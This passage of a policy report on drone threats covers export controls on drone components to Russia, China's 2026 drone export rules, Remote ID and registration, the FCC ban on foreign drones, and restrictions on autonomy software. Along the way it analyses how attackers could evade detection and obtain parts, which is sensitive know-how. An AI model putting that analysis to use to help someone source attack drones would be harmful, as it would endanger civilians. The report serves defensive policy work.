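| Bank of Finland institute | Rise in Chinese prices for controlled goods, 2021–2024 | 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers |

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), the source of the Bank of Finland figures, compares price changes for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods after the invasion, then looks separately at China and Turkey. The prices Russia paid for controlled Chinese goods rose by about 72 percent relative to those other buyers paid (1.87 ÷ 1.09). Turkish sellers charged Russian importers 25 to 55 percent more than other customers for sanctioned goods, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025).

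KSE's 300 percent premium means that Russia pays four times as much as China's other customers. Russia was already paying a premium in 2021, so the figure doesn't mean that the price quadrupled. If Russia paid about 2.3 times as much as other customers then, a further 72 percent increase would bring the ratio to four, so the two studies' findings may well be consistent. The match can only be rough, because the studies cover different goods and slightly different years.

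KSE's own two figures differ for other reasons. One is that they compare Russian prices with different baselines. Suppose China sells a part to most customers for $10 while the average world price is $30. A Russian buyer who pays China $40 pays 300 percent more than China's other customers, but only a third more than the world price. Russia also gets some of the most heavily traded goods from other suppliers with little or no markup. Paying "four times the price" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Russia's drone factories spend four times as much on parts as a competitor would.

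KSE's calculations for the Chinese premium end in August 2025. Its results also depend on how the researchers treat outliers and average very different goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that controls caused the markups. They found no immediate jump after the American threat to foreign banks, and they say the overall premium seems to have declined recently, for reasons they haven't established.

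Ball bearings are the clearest example. The Moscow Times reports that Russia's imports of them from China rose 76 percent in dollars but fell 13 percent in units, so the average bearing cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87). Some of the increase could come from buying better bearings, but a country that simply wanted more and better ones would not normally end up with fewer. The average also includes bearings for trains and mining machines, so it is weak evidence about drones in particular.

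There is also evidence of damage besides prices. *Trade sanctions*, a study that combines customs records with company accounts and railway data, concludes that export sanctions on Russia have had "far-reaching adverse effects," contrary to widespread claims that they don't work.

### What investigators find in wreckage

Ukrainian investigators still find foreign parts in almost everything Russia fires. War & Sanctions, a public database run by Ukraine's military intelligence agency, held 6,377 component records by November 2026. The records list Nvidia Jetson computers found in several drones and a cruise missile. The Jetson is a palm-sized computer, sold for robots and smart cameras, that can recognize objects in video without a radio link.

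The number of records is a poor measure of leakage. It grows whenever investigators examine more wreckage, and it can't fall even if a control works. A record also doesn't show whether the part left its maker before or after the controls began.

CAR provides better evidence because it describes its samples. Investigators examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shaheds and their Russian versions, found between 2022 and 2024. They could identify the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of those had foreign brands, from companies in 13 countries. Some parts are counterfeits, so the brand isn't always the maker. A Shahed recovered in April 2023 contained a power converter that a Chinese company had made that January, so the converter can't have come from a prewar stockpile.

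By contrast, in a Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 percent of those dated 2023. Russia apparently had to use old foreign stock and find domestic replacements for this missile, as an effective control should force it to do. But this is a single missile, and drones depend much more on imports. In CAR's larger sample, about a third of the parts in Russian missiles were Russian, roughly five times the share in Russian drones.

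Russia's drones can still be full of foreign parts after its imports have halved, because drones need only a small share of what Russia imports. If each long-range drone contained $10,000 worth of listed parts and Russia built 5,000 a month, it would need $50 million worth of those parts a month. India alone sold Russia $137 million worth of listed goods in August 2024, enough for almost three months at that rate if they had all been the right parts. A government at war can also supply drone factories first and leave civilian industry short. Export controls will therefore reduce the number of drones flown only if they cut total supply very deeply or block a part that nobody can replace.

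### Which parts are worth controlling

CAR found that more than 90 percent of the parts in its sample were on the Common High Priority list, and that more than a quarter of those from Shaheds were in the top tier. By that test, the list is accurate. Hayes criticizes it as too broad because it also covers a great deal of harmless trade. Many of the simpler items come from countries that don't apply the list. Both judgments can be right, since the list can include nearly every part of a Shahed and still be too broad to police well.

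The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, was meant for missiles and large drones. A finished Shahed meets the regime's thresholds, but very few of its parts do. Hayes adds that the explosive may be the only military item on such a drone, and that someone may fit it just before launch.

Hayes thinks export controls on small hobby drones and their parts look impractical because the parts are so widely available. The table applies the same reasoning to other components.

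| Component | Who else buys it | Prospects for a control |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines and large piston engines | A few aircraft and drone makers | Good, if the maker's government enforces it |
| Autopilots for long-range drones | Makers of survey, farm and cargo drones | Fair |
| Small computers for image recognition | Makers of robots and cameras, universities | Fair for bulk orders, poor for single units |
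| Ordinary chips and satellite receivers | Makers of almost any electronics | Can raise the price, seldom stops supply |
| Motors, cameras and batteries for small drones | Hobbyists everywhere | Poor |

Engines are the best component to control because a drone can't fly without one, they are bulky, and few factories make them. Both of Russia's new jet models use engines from the same Chinese company. Blocking the Nvidia computers would be worthwhile but probably less effective, since some Russian designs already work with a computer that costs about $100.

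For everything else, Hayes recommends stricter end-use rules instead of longer lists. Exporters would need a license for any part, listed or not, if they had reason to suspect a prohibited use, so they couldn't avoid the requirement by not asking how the part would be used. Hayes acknowledges that the rule wouldn't affect parts made in countries that don't adopt it.

### China's rules of November 2026

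China makes most of these parts, so its export controls could matter more than those of all the sanctioning countries combined. On October 19, 2026, it announced new controls on drones and their components, which took effect on November 18. The thresholds below come from the official text, as published by Xinhua in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号* (2026).

| Item | Covered if | What the exporter needs |
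|---|---|---|
| Autopilots | Specially designed for drones | License |
| Piston and other aircraft engines for drones | More than 16 kilowatts of continuous power | License |
| Turbojet engines for drones | At least 400 newtons of thrust | License |
| Radios for controlled drones | At least 1 watt of effective radiated power on board, or one station can control more than 10 drones | License |
| Electric propeller motors | At least 48 volts and 3 kilowatts, at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute, with a high power-to-weight ratio | License |
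| Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for 3 hours or more | All | License |
| Drones that do so for 30 minutes to 3 hours | Able to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46 km/h | Registration before each shipment |

The rules also cover the motors' speed controllers, some carbon-fiber propeller blades, and related technology and software.

The rules require licenses for these exports but don't ban them. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that it will approve applications that meet the requirements. The rules don't name Russia or specify how officials should treat a Russian buyer. The license requirement lets Beijing refuse exports, but outsiders can learn whether it does so only by tracking which components reach buyers.

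Part of the package loosens older limits. *优化无人机出口管制及时且必要* (Guo Xiaobing, 2026) explains that drones able to fly for one to three hours used to need a license and now need only registration. The limit for drones that carry spraying tanks rose from 20 liters to 80. China also dropped a 2024 clause that barred exporters from selling any unlisted drone if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer wanted it for military purposes. General export law still applies to sales that threaten national security or might help terrorists or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Guo directs an arms-control center at a Chinese state think tank and approves of the changes, so he has no reason to exaggerate how much they loosen the limits.

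He also mentions that high-power aircraft engines have been on China's list since July 2023. Russia scaled up its production of Gerans during those three years. The license requirement evidently didn't prevent that, whether because officials granted licenses, exporters avoided applying, or Russia found engines elsewhere.

The change at customs is more promising. Exporters must now declare the technical details of goods that come close to a threshold, and of goods that meet it but supposedly have another use. They must also state on the form whether the item is controlled. If customs officers doubt the answer, they can hold the shipment while they check. This addresses relabeling directly, but only if someone reads the forms and can recognize a drone engine.

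Ukraine's government has welcomed the rules. Its sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says the list includes engines for the Geran (Vivdych, 2026, *Licensed, not banned*). According to The Moscow Times, he has given China details of the components and their manufacturers and hopes for strict enforcement, but says the rules still don't cover some critical parts.

Nobody had published a measured effect by early December. It was too soon to expect one, because the rules had been in force for less than three weeks and parts that left China earlier will keep going into new drones. If Russia holds three months' stock of engines, launches wouldn't fall until late February 2027 even if shipments stopped completely on November 18. A fall in attacks before then would more likely come from weather, damage to a factory or a decision to save drones for a larger raid.

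### The cost to defenders

Ukraine's drone makers depend on many of the same suppliers. Almost nine in ten use Chinese components, and these companies make interceptors as well as strike drones. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) warns that Russia might get Chinese approval for its orders while Ukraine faces delays, extra inspections and higher prices. Some Chinese products reach Ukraine through intermediaries in other European countries, and tighter checks on end users could stop those shipments too.

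The motor limits describe big, slow-turning motors like those on heavy multirotor drones, which Ukraine uses to carry bombs and supplies. Motors on FPV and interceptor drones are smaller and spin much faster, so the limits should not cover them. The effect on autopilots is harder to predict because the announcement sets no minimum size for them. If Chinese customs officers count the simple flight controller in an FPV drone as an autopilot, the rule could slow the supply of the cheapest drones to both sides.

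American buyers face a similar problem. In August 2026 China ordered case-by-case reviews of controlled drones, parts and technology going to the United States and excluded them from simplified licensing, according to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026). A city buying counter-drone equipment should therefore ask the vendor which parts come from China and how many months' supply of them it holds.

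A reserve of parts needn't be expensive. If each interceptor used $200 worth of Chinese parts and a country built 1,000 a day, a 90-day reserve would cost $18 million, about as much as six Patriot missiles. It would also give manufacturers three months to find another supplier. When designs change every few months, a much larger reserve could become obsolete before it is used.

Governments that press Beijing for strict controls should ask for checks on the buyer before lower thresholds. A lower threshold blocks a motor whether it is going to a Ukrainian interceptor factory or a Russian drone plant, while a check on end users can in principle block one sale and allow the other. But China decides which buyers are acceptable, and Ukraine has more to lose than Russia if Chinese officials apply the rules unevenly.

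### Does the evidence apply to a small group?

The trade data all concerns a state that buys in bulk. A group that wants 20 small drones needs too few parts to show up in customs statistics. Higher prices wouldn't stop it either. An 87 percent increase would raise the price of a $500 FPV drone to $935, which matters to an army that loses thousands of drones a day but is trivial for a group planning a single attack.

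A militia with a state sponsor is different because it gets parts through the sponsor's supply chain. CAR traced a Japanese-made part in a Shahed that fell in Ukraine to a production batch sold to a Hong Kong company in 2017. United Nations investigators had found the same model of part in delta-winged drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Whatever makes Shahed parts scarcer for Iran should eventually make them scarcer for the Houthis too.

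For a group without a sponsor, a control is more useful as a source of warnings than as a way to cut supply. Suppose customs officers and sellers flag one suspicious order in 20. A state that places 1,000 orders a month loses 50 and simply orders again. A group that places one order has a 95 percent chance of getting its part. If it needs 20 separate orders, however, the chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is

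1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A group's flagged order usually has a name and address that police can use to find the other members, whereas a flagged Russian order leads to a front company that is replaced within weeks. The estimate assumes that each order has the same independent chance of attracting attention. For ordinary hobby parts, that chance is much less than one in 20, or sellers would be reporting half of their customers.

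Export controls on engines and long-range autopilots should make it harder for an independent group to build a drone like the Shahed, but they will do very little to protect a city from a few FPV drones.

### Signs that a control is working, leaking or only being relabeled

| Evidence | Working | Leaking | Only relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Units fall, as well as dollars | Units recover as sales through new countries grow | One tariff code falls and a similar one rises by about as much |
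| Price | Stays well above what other buyers pay | Drifts back toward what others pay | The average price in a category jumps for no market reason |
| Wreckage | Foreign parts are old, or inferior parts replace them | Foreign parts have dates after the control began | The same part appears under another brand or without markings |

No single row is enough to judge whether the controls are working. KSE's finding that Russia's overall premium has declined could mean that the controls are leaking, that Russia has moved to cheaper goods, or that the latest data are incomplete. If the number of units rose during the same months, leaking would be the most likely explanation.

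It can be hard to tell whether exported network equipment is being diverted to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little sign that sanctioning countries were sending listed goods to Russia through its customs-union partners on a large scale. But exports of network equipment to those partners did rise, mostly from Sweden, the United States and Latvia. There was no such rise from the Netherlands, once Russia's main supplier. Kazakhstan, one of the partners, may have needed the equipment, or some of it may have gone on to Russia. Swedish export officials could settle the question for their own country's companies by asking a few of the largest buyers to show where the equipment is installed.

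Date codes on engines would be the best test of China's rules. Engines are large enough to survive many crashes, and drones go from factory to launch quickly. Ukrainian investigators could record the production month of every Chinese engine they recover and publish the totals each quarter. If they find engines made in January 2027 by that summer, China is either granting licenses or failing to stop unlicensed sales. If the newest engines all date from before November 18, the control is probably working. If the engines have no dates, somebody is trying to hide where they came from.

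## Registering drones and restricting their sale

Export licensing hardly affects someone who needs only one or two small drones, so governments also regulate the people who buy and fly them. Registration and Remote ID help police find careless pilots but do much less against a determined attacker. The United States also restricts sales of foreign-made drones. These restrictions mainly address spying and dependence on foreign factories, although officials partly justify them as protection from attack.

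### What the rules require

Registration puts an owner's name and contact details in a government database. American hobbyists pay $5 every three years for one registration that covers all their drones, while commercial operators register each aircraft. The EU and Britain generally register the operator rather than the aircraft. Pilot tests cover basics such as height limits and where flying is illegal.

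A Remote ID signal gives the drone's identity, position and height, and the location of its pilot or takeoff point, about once a second. Most new camera drones have a Remote ID transmitter built in, and owners can add a small one to older drones. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Hobbyists with a drone over 250 g (0.55 lb); anyone flying for work, at any weight | Operators of drones of 250 g or more, or of lighter ones with a camera, except toys | Operators of drones of 100 g or more with a camera, or 250 g without |
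| Pilot test | Free online test for hobbyists; supervised exam for commercial pilots | Online test from 250 g | Online test from 100 g since January 1, 2026 |
| Remote ID | Since September 2023, enforced since March 2024, for drones that need registration | Since January 1, 2024, for most new models of 250 g or more | Since January 1, 2026, for most new models with a British class mark; from January 1, 2028, for most other drones of 100 g or more with a camera |
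| Home-built drones | Need an add-on transmitter outside approved flying fields | Usually need no Remote ID if flown well away from people | Most with a camera will need Remote ID from 2028 |

During a flight, the drone's signal gives the pilot's location, so police with a receiver can go straight to a pilot 600 meters away instead of searching more than a square kilometer. In the United States, the signal doesn't include a name, so police ask the FAA to match the drone's serial number to its owner. They can also do this after the flight, using a recorded signal or a crashed drone, and then seek a warrant for purchase records and flight logs.

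Remote ID works only if police know how to use it. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, found that local police often knew little about it. The broadcast signal also reaches only nearby receivers. Commercial drone users told GAO that advanced operations need live data over a network, such as a cellular one, but a group representing them said the industry was generally unwilling to build a network system in addition to the broadcast one.

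### How many people comply

FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* lists 837,513 registered drones in November 2025. The true number is probably higher, because 371,334 of these registrations belong to hobbyists, who may each own several drones. The National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats* reports that an unknown number of drones are unregistered.

The register also loses people who forget to renew. In early 2018 it held 878,000 hobby drones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Hobby registrations later fell by 60 percent in one month, when the first three-year renewals came due, according to figures relayed by DroneXL (2021). Most of the drones with lapsed registrations presumably still existed. An investigator who finds no current registration for a drone can therefore infer very little about its owner's intentions.

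Nobody has published a national rate of compliance with Remote ID. The closest figure comes from Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, which checked registration records and found that 4,612 aircraft from four makers, or 62 percent of those makers' registered aircraft, appeared not to comply. That implies a total of about 7,500, far too few to include all the ordinary camera drones from DJI, one of the four makers and the Chinese company that dominates the American market. The other three mainly make farm drones, so the check probably covers large sprayers. The firm also compared only paperwork and didn't test whether the aircraft transmitted in flight.

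A nominally compliant drone may still transmit poorly. The flight-test study *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* found gaps between makers' specifications and what their drones broadcast. It concluded that the standards need refinement before anyone relies on the data for more than basic identification.

A city could measure compliance with Remote ID rules near one site in a few weeks. It would put a radar and a camera beside a Remote ID receiver, count the drones each detects, and calculate what share of those large enough to need Remote ID were broadcasting. Local police would learn more from this than from the national register.

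### From no-fly zones to warnings

Many drones carry a map of restricted areas and check their position against it using satellite navigation. DJI used to block its drones from taking off in places such as airports unless the pilot had unlocked the zone. In January 2025 it replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had done in much of Europe the year before. The company argued that the operator, not the manufacturer, should be responsible for obeying the law.

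There is no good study of what followed the change. In the Aviation Week article *Study Highlights Drone Remote ID Limitations*, Warwick treats it as a safety concern because DJI has so much of the market. The FAA counted 411 illegal drone flights near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up from 327 a year earlier. The increase is consistent with that concern, but the New Jersey drone scare had just made people more likely to report drones, and an increase in flying could also have raised the count.

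The old system wasn't reliable either. On January 9, 2025, four days before the American change, a drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's built-in restrictions, which had failed to stop him. Common flight-planning tools also often omit heliports from their maps, according to DroneXL (2026), reporting on FAA research.

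Enforced zones also block pilots who have permission to fly. From January to November 2025, the FAA's online system issued 688,716 authorizations for flights in controlled airspace, or about 2,060 a day. Many of those flights would have been outside DJI's old zones, but some pilots would have needed an unlock, and a rescue team may not have time to get one. A reasonable compromise would be to require enforced zones only where almost nobody has a reason to fly, such as over runways and prisons, and to rely on warnings elsewhere. This would work only on drones that still run the manufacturer's software.

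### The drone that doesn't identify itself

The central objection to all these rules is that a person planning an attack won't follow them. American law requires a home-built drone flown outside approved fields to carry a transmitter, but the builder can leave it out. The drone that crashed near a Pennsylvania substation in 2020 was a shop-bought model, and someone had removed its camera, memory card and identifying marks. That person would very likely have disabled a tracking signal too.

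Remote ID won't stop a drone that doesn't broadcast its identity. Supporters say the rules still help because they reduce careless flying, make drones that aren't broadcasting stand out, and give prosecutors an offense to charge.

The first of these benefits is real. Almost everyone police dealt with at the World Cup was a hobbyist, and the sooner officers find each one, the more attention they can give to a drone they can't explain. A pilot who has taken a test and seen an on-screen warning may also decide not to fly.

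Whether silence is suspicious depends on how many ordinary pilots comply. Suppose *n* ordinary drones fly near a site in a year and a share *c* of them broadcast, while *h* hostile drones don't. Then

chance that a silent drone is hostile = *h* ÷ (*h* + *n*(1 − *c*)).

With 1,000 ordinary drones and one hostile drone, the results are as follows.

| Ordinary drones that broadcast | Silent ordinary drones | Chance that a silent drone is hostile |
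|---|---|---|
| 38% (as in the lawyer's check) | 620 | 1 in 621 |
| 95% | 50 | 1 in 51 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 in 11 |

If only 38 percent of drones broadcast Remote ID, police can infer almost nothing from a drone's silence. If 99 percent do, silence is a good reason to send officers at once, though still a poor reason to bring the drone down over a crowd. Many silent drones are lawful, because American hobbyists can fly drones under 250 grams without Remote ID. Britain's 100-gram threshold should reduce that problem from 2028. Police still need radar or cameras to notice a silent drone, so Remote ID saves money on investigating drones but not on detecting them.

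Registration laws give prosecutors a charge they may be able to prove when they can't yet prove that someone was planning an attack. In the United States, knowingly flying an unregistered drone can bring up to three years in prison. This could matter if police catch someone practicing. The penalty won't deter a person who expects to die or be caught, and there is no published count of convictions that depended on registration or Remote ID.

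For a local official, registration and sales rules are worth enforcing because they cost little and make other defenses work better. But they don't justify buying less radar or leaving transformers uncovered.

### The American list of foreign-made drones

Most radio equipment needs approval from the FCC before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. On December 22, 2025, the agency added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that cannot get new approvals. The ban applies to drones from allied countries as well as China.

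FCC (2026) explains that the components include flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors only if they are designed mainly for drones. Parts that never needed radio approval, such as generic batteries, still don't need it. The agency has since added exemptions and proposed tighter limits.

| Product | Import and sale | Use by people who already own it |
|---|---|---|
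| Foreign model approved before the listing | Legal | Legal |
| New foreign model without an exemption | Banned | Generally illegal if the FCC never approved it |
| Drone on the Pentagon's cleared list, or made in the US with at least 65% American components by value | Legal with normal FCC approval; exemption runs to January 1, 2028 | Legal |
| Toy drone, or model with individual clearance from the Pentagon or Homeland Security | Legal with normal FCC approval | Legal |
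| Approved foreign model that the FCC calls "military-grade" | Legal for now; the FCC has proposed a ban | Legal, even under the proposal |

The exemptions were originally due to end on January 1, 2027, but in July 2026 the FCC extended them by a year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), warns that even a new variant of an approved model needs new approval. The FCC has waived this requirement for some modifications, according to Akin's *FCC Announces a ‘Waiver of Prohibitions’ on Certain Permissive Changes*.

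Enforcement relies heavily on what applicants say. They must certify that a drone wasn't made abroad, but the FCC doesn't require any specific document as proof. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans* describes the first case the agency brought to revoke approvals for evading the list. Odyssey Robot had told the FCC that a Texas company assembled its drone. When investigators called that company, it denied any relationship with Odyssey, and Odyssey's test report showed that the drone had been tested in Shenzhen, China. The same relabeling problem weakens export controls, and calling supposed factories seems an easy way to find more cases.

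### Spying, supply and attack

FCC (2025) lists attacks and disruption, surveillance, data theft, and dependence on foreign suppliers as reasons for the ban. An official should judge each reason separately, because the ban does far more to address some of these problems than others.

The case for restricting foreign drones is fairly strong on spying and supply. A foreign manufacturer could collect data from its drones or be ordered by its government to disable them, and a country that imports most of its drones could run short in a war. The exemptions fit these concerns. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption* (2026) explains that drones on the Pentagon's list have passed checks on cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, while the American-content test is meant to build up domestic industry. The FCC credits the exemptions with drawing more than $4 billion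 into American manufacturing since the listing. But a ban on new models can't remove the risk from foreign drones already in use, and it doesn't stop a spy from flying an American one. The governors' association mentions a Chinese national who was caught using drones to watch naval sites in Virginia, and the drones' maker made no difference in that case.

Protection against an attacker who buys a drone is much weaker. None of the exemption tests covers whether someone could attach explosives to the drone. American quadcopters can carry grenades as well as Chinese quadcopters can, and attackers can still buy older foreign models or use the millions already sold.

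The FCC addressed attacks more directly in July 2026, when it proposed to stop sales of foreign drones with certain capabilities even if it had already approved them. In that proposal, FCC (2026) treats a drone as "military-grade" if it meets any one of these tests:

- It weighs at least 55 pounds (25 kg) at takeoff.
- It can spray pesticides or similar substances.
- It has a thermal camera.
- It has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.
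- It is a docking station that launches and recharges drones.
- It is designed to carry military equipment.
- It is built to fly in coordinated swarms, including for light shows.

The agency's concern about heavy drones and sprayers is reasonable, because a heavy drone can carry a large bomb and a sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent. But American-made drones with the same abilities would stay on sale. A 4-kilogram FPV drone with an ordinary camera meets none of the tests, although it is closer to what an independent group would use. If the aim is to prevent attacks, it would make more sense for sellers to check who is buying any heavy drone or sprayer, wherever it was made. These purchases are rare enough for sellers to ask buyers what they grow or carry.

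The proposal would take effect 180 days after publication in the Federal Register. It was still a proposal on December 1, 2026, when Timm (2026) criticized it in a gun magazine article, *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*.

### What lawful users pay

Registration costs American hobbyists only $5 every three years, or about $620,000 a year for all 371,334 of them. People who build their own drones pay more because they must buy a transmitter or travel to an approved field. The import rules mainly reduce the choice of drones. Smith (2026), in *The FCC Ban Impacts Another Budget-Friendly 4K Drone (For Now)*, gives the example of the Potensic Atom 3, a cheap new camera drone caught by the ban.

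The FCC expects its "military-grade" proposal to have little economic effect because most hobbyists don't fly such drones. But Chen (2026) points out in *The FCC wants to ban drones with LiDAR that it previously approved* that the proposal would cover DJI drones with lidar, which some consumer models use to avoid obstacles. Farmers would lose foreign sprayers, many of which also exceed the weight limit. A separate proposal would stop all sales by XAG, a large Chinese maker of farm drones.

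Rescuers have the best case for an exemption. The proposal exempts purchases for the federal government but not for a sheriff or a volunteer rescue team. Timm, who has used drones professionally for years, calls thermal imaging one of the most effective tools for search and rescue. Teams could keep the drones they have but would face higher prices when replacing them. If a foreign thermal drone cost $6,000 and an approved one $15,000, for example, a county with $30,000 could replace two drones instead of five, and might search more slowly for a missing child.

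TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports objections from sheriffs and farmers. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentage doesn't measure public opinion. But even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, which stands to gain customers, wouldn't fully endorse the proposal.

The privacy problem comes from Remote ID, which lets anyone nearby with a suitable phone app, including an angry neighbor or a thief who wants the drone, see where an American pilot is standing. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2022, rejecting a claim that it was an unconstitutional search. Governments could reduce the danger by encrypting the pilot's position so that only police could read it, but every patrol would then need a working key, and many local forces already struggle to use the unencrypted signal.

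## Restricting autonomy software

Autonomy software is harder to restrict than engines or aircraft, because anyone who has it can copy it for free and send it abroad without going through customs. Most export laws exempt published code, and the 2026 treaty talks ended without binding rules. The most promising thing to restrict is the finished guidance module, a physical product that a small group would struggle to make.

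### What a government could restrict

| Item | Who holds it | Cost of copying | Where a government could enforce a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-control code, which keeps a drone stable and on course | Open-source projects, drone makers, everyone who has downloaded it | None | At companies that sell or support it, but not on copies already downloaded |
| Trained recognition models | Universities and AI companies (general models); armies and arms makers (military ones) | None | At organizations that keep their models private |
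| Training data | Armies (combat video); anyone with a camera (ordinary pictures) | Very little | At the platform that stores it |
| Finished guidance modules | Their makers and the units that buy them | The price of another module | At the factory, the point of sale and the border |
| Small onboard computers | Chip makers, distributors, makers of robots and cameras | The price of another computer | At the distributor, mainly for bulk orders |

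Training data can take far more work to make than to copy. Ukraine has 5 million labeled frames of battlefield video, according to *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. If labeling a frame took 30 seconds, one person would need about 21 years of full-time work to label them all. At 200 kilobytes a frame, they would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Ukraine sensibly gives access only to approved companies.

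Guarding that data does little to protect a city outside the war, though, because the frames show tanks, artillery, soldiers and military drones, and free general-purpose models already recognize cars and people. A determined organization can also collect its own pictures. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine prepared for its June 2025 attack on Russian bombers by training software on old Russian planes in museums.

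Software can also leak from captured or crashed drones, because whoever finds the wreck may be able to copy any software that isn't encrypted. The Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an unencrypted Nvidia computer, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

### How far the software has spread

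According to the Ukrainian ministry, more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, and more than 70 AI systems are in use against Russian targets. The government's online marketplace for military units offers 46 AI products. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI.

The 46 products include target recognition and terminal guidance, but also optical stabilization, which steadies the picture. The figures therefore don't mean that 70 kinds of drone choose their own targets. The ministry also says that a human operator makes the final decision on each target.

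The number of companies matters because any one of them can lose the software to a thief or a departing employee. If each of 200 companies had a 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

With five companies, it would be about 5 percent. Keeping the software secret would have been much easier before September 2025, when mass production of the best-known module began.

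### How export law treats guidance software

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons, including software designed for them, and the Commerce Department handles exports of most civilian and dual-use products. Commerce relaxed its drone rules twice in 2026. Under the old rules, exporters needed a license to send many mid-range civilian drones anywhere except Australia, Canada and Britain, according to the Federal Register. A January rule exempted more destinations because similar drones were available from many countries.

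The second rule took effect on August 13. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, removed national security controls on software for drones that fly for less than three hours. The previous limit was 30 minutes. Exporters can now send much civilian drone software, including updates, to most countries without a license, according to Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026). In *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the law firm Steptoe notes that exporters still need licenses for certain military buyers and embargoed countries, and that stricter controls apply to drones with a range of 300 kilometers or more.

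A Shahed takes more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometers, so software specially designed for a drone like it stays on the list. An FPV drone seldom flies for 30 minutes, so it falls below both the old limit and the new one.

| Rules | Guidance software covered | Published code |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Mainly software for drones that fly for 3 hours or 300 km; looser limits below that | Exempt |
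| US State Department | Software designed for weapons | Narrower exemption; the department has treated posting files online as an export |
| EU dual-use regulation | Software specially designed or modified to operate listed drones | Exempt if "in the public domain" |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Software for missiles and longer-range drones | Exempt |

The missile regime has 35 member nations (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 2018). Russia is a member, but China and Iran aren't. Each member enforces the shared list through its own laws.

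Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official text of the American exemption, unclassified software falls outside the Commerce Department's export rules once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from an American national laboratory, confirms that posting it on a public website is enough. Oddly, a company may therefore need a license to send private code to one foreign customer, but not to publish the same code for everyone.

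There are good reasons for the exemption. Requiring a license wouldn't remove code from circulation once thousands of people have it, and researchers could hardly work together if each shared program needed approval. A license requirement would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

Congress or an agency could still make exceptions. The Commerce Department's exemption for published files already excludes those that let a machine make a gun. But when the State Department ordered a Texas group in 2013 to take its plans for a printable pistol off the internet, people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times.

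Controls on recognition software have been narrow. In January 2020 the Commerce Department put a temporary control on one type of software for training neural networks to find objects in aerial and satellite images. Published tools that did similar work remained exempt.

### ArduPilot and its makers

ArduPilot is a free autopilot program that hobbyists and professionals have developed together since about 2009. According to its website, commercial operators, hobbyists and researchers all use the same program, and aerial mapping is a typical job.

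Ukraine used ArduPilot in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Some accounts called the drones fully autonomous, but Lawfare, an American national security site, found no evidence for that. The released footage suggests that ArduPilot flew the drones to preset points, where they could continue or wait for commands. Survey companies need the same ordinary autopilot function to photograph fields.

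ArduPilot's developers oppose military use of the program. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that use it. The project can ban contributors who break the pledge or reject their code, but it has no such power over a user who downloads the program and never asks for help.

ArduPilot's license lets anyone run and change the program for any purpose. To forbid its use in weapons, the project would need the consent of the many people who own parts of the code, and everyone could still use the older versions. In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member replying for the developers acknowledged that ArduPilot had been used as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The member said the team could do little except withhold its support and publicity, and added that search-and-rescue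 equipment, which the team does support, can be very close to a weaponized version.

Robot makers have tried a similar pledge. Open Robotics announced in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) that it and five other companies had signed an open letter. The signers included Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers appeared on television with rifle-carrying robots that looked like Unitree's, and the company said it had not sold them to the army. Pledges like these give honest engineers a reason to refuse a job, but a city can't rely on them to protect civilians.

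### The case for a ban

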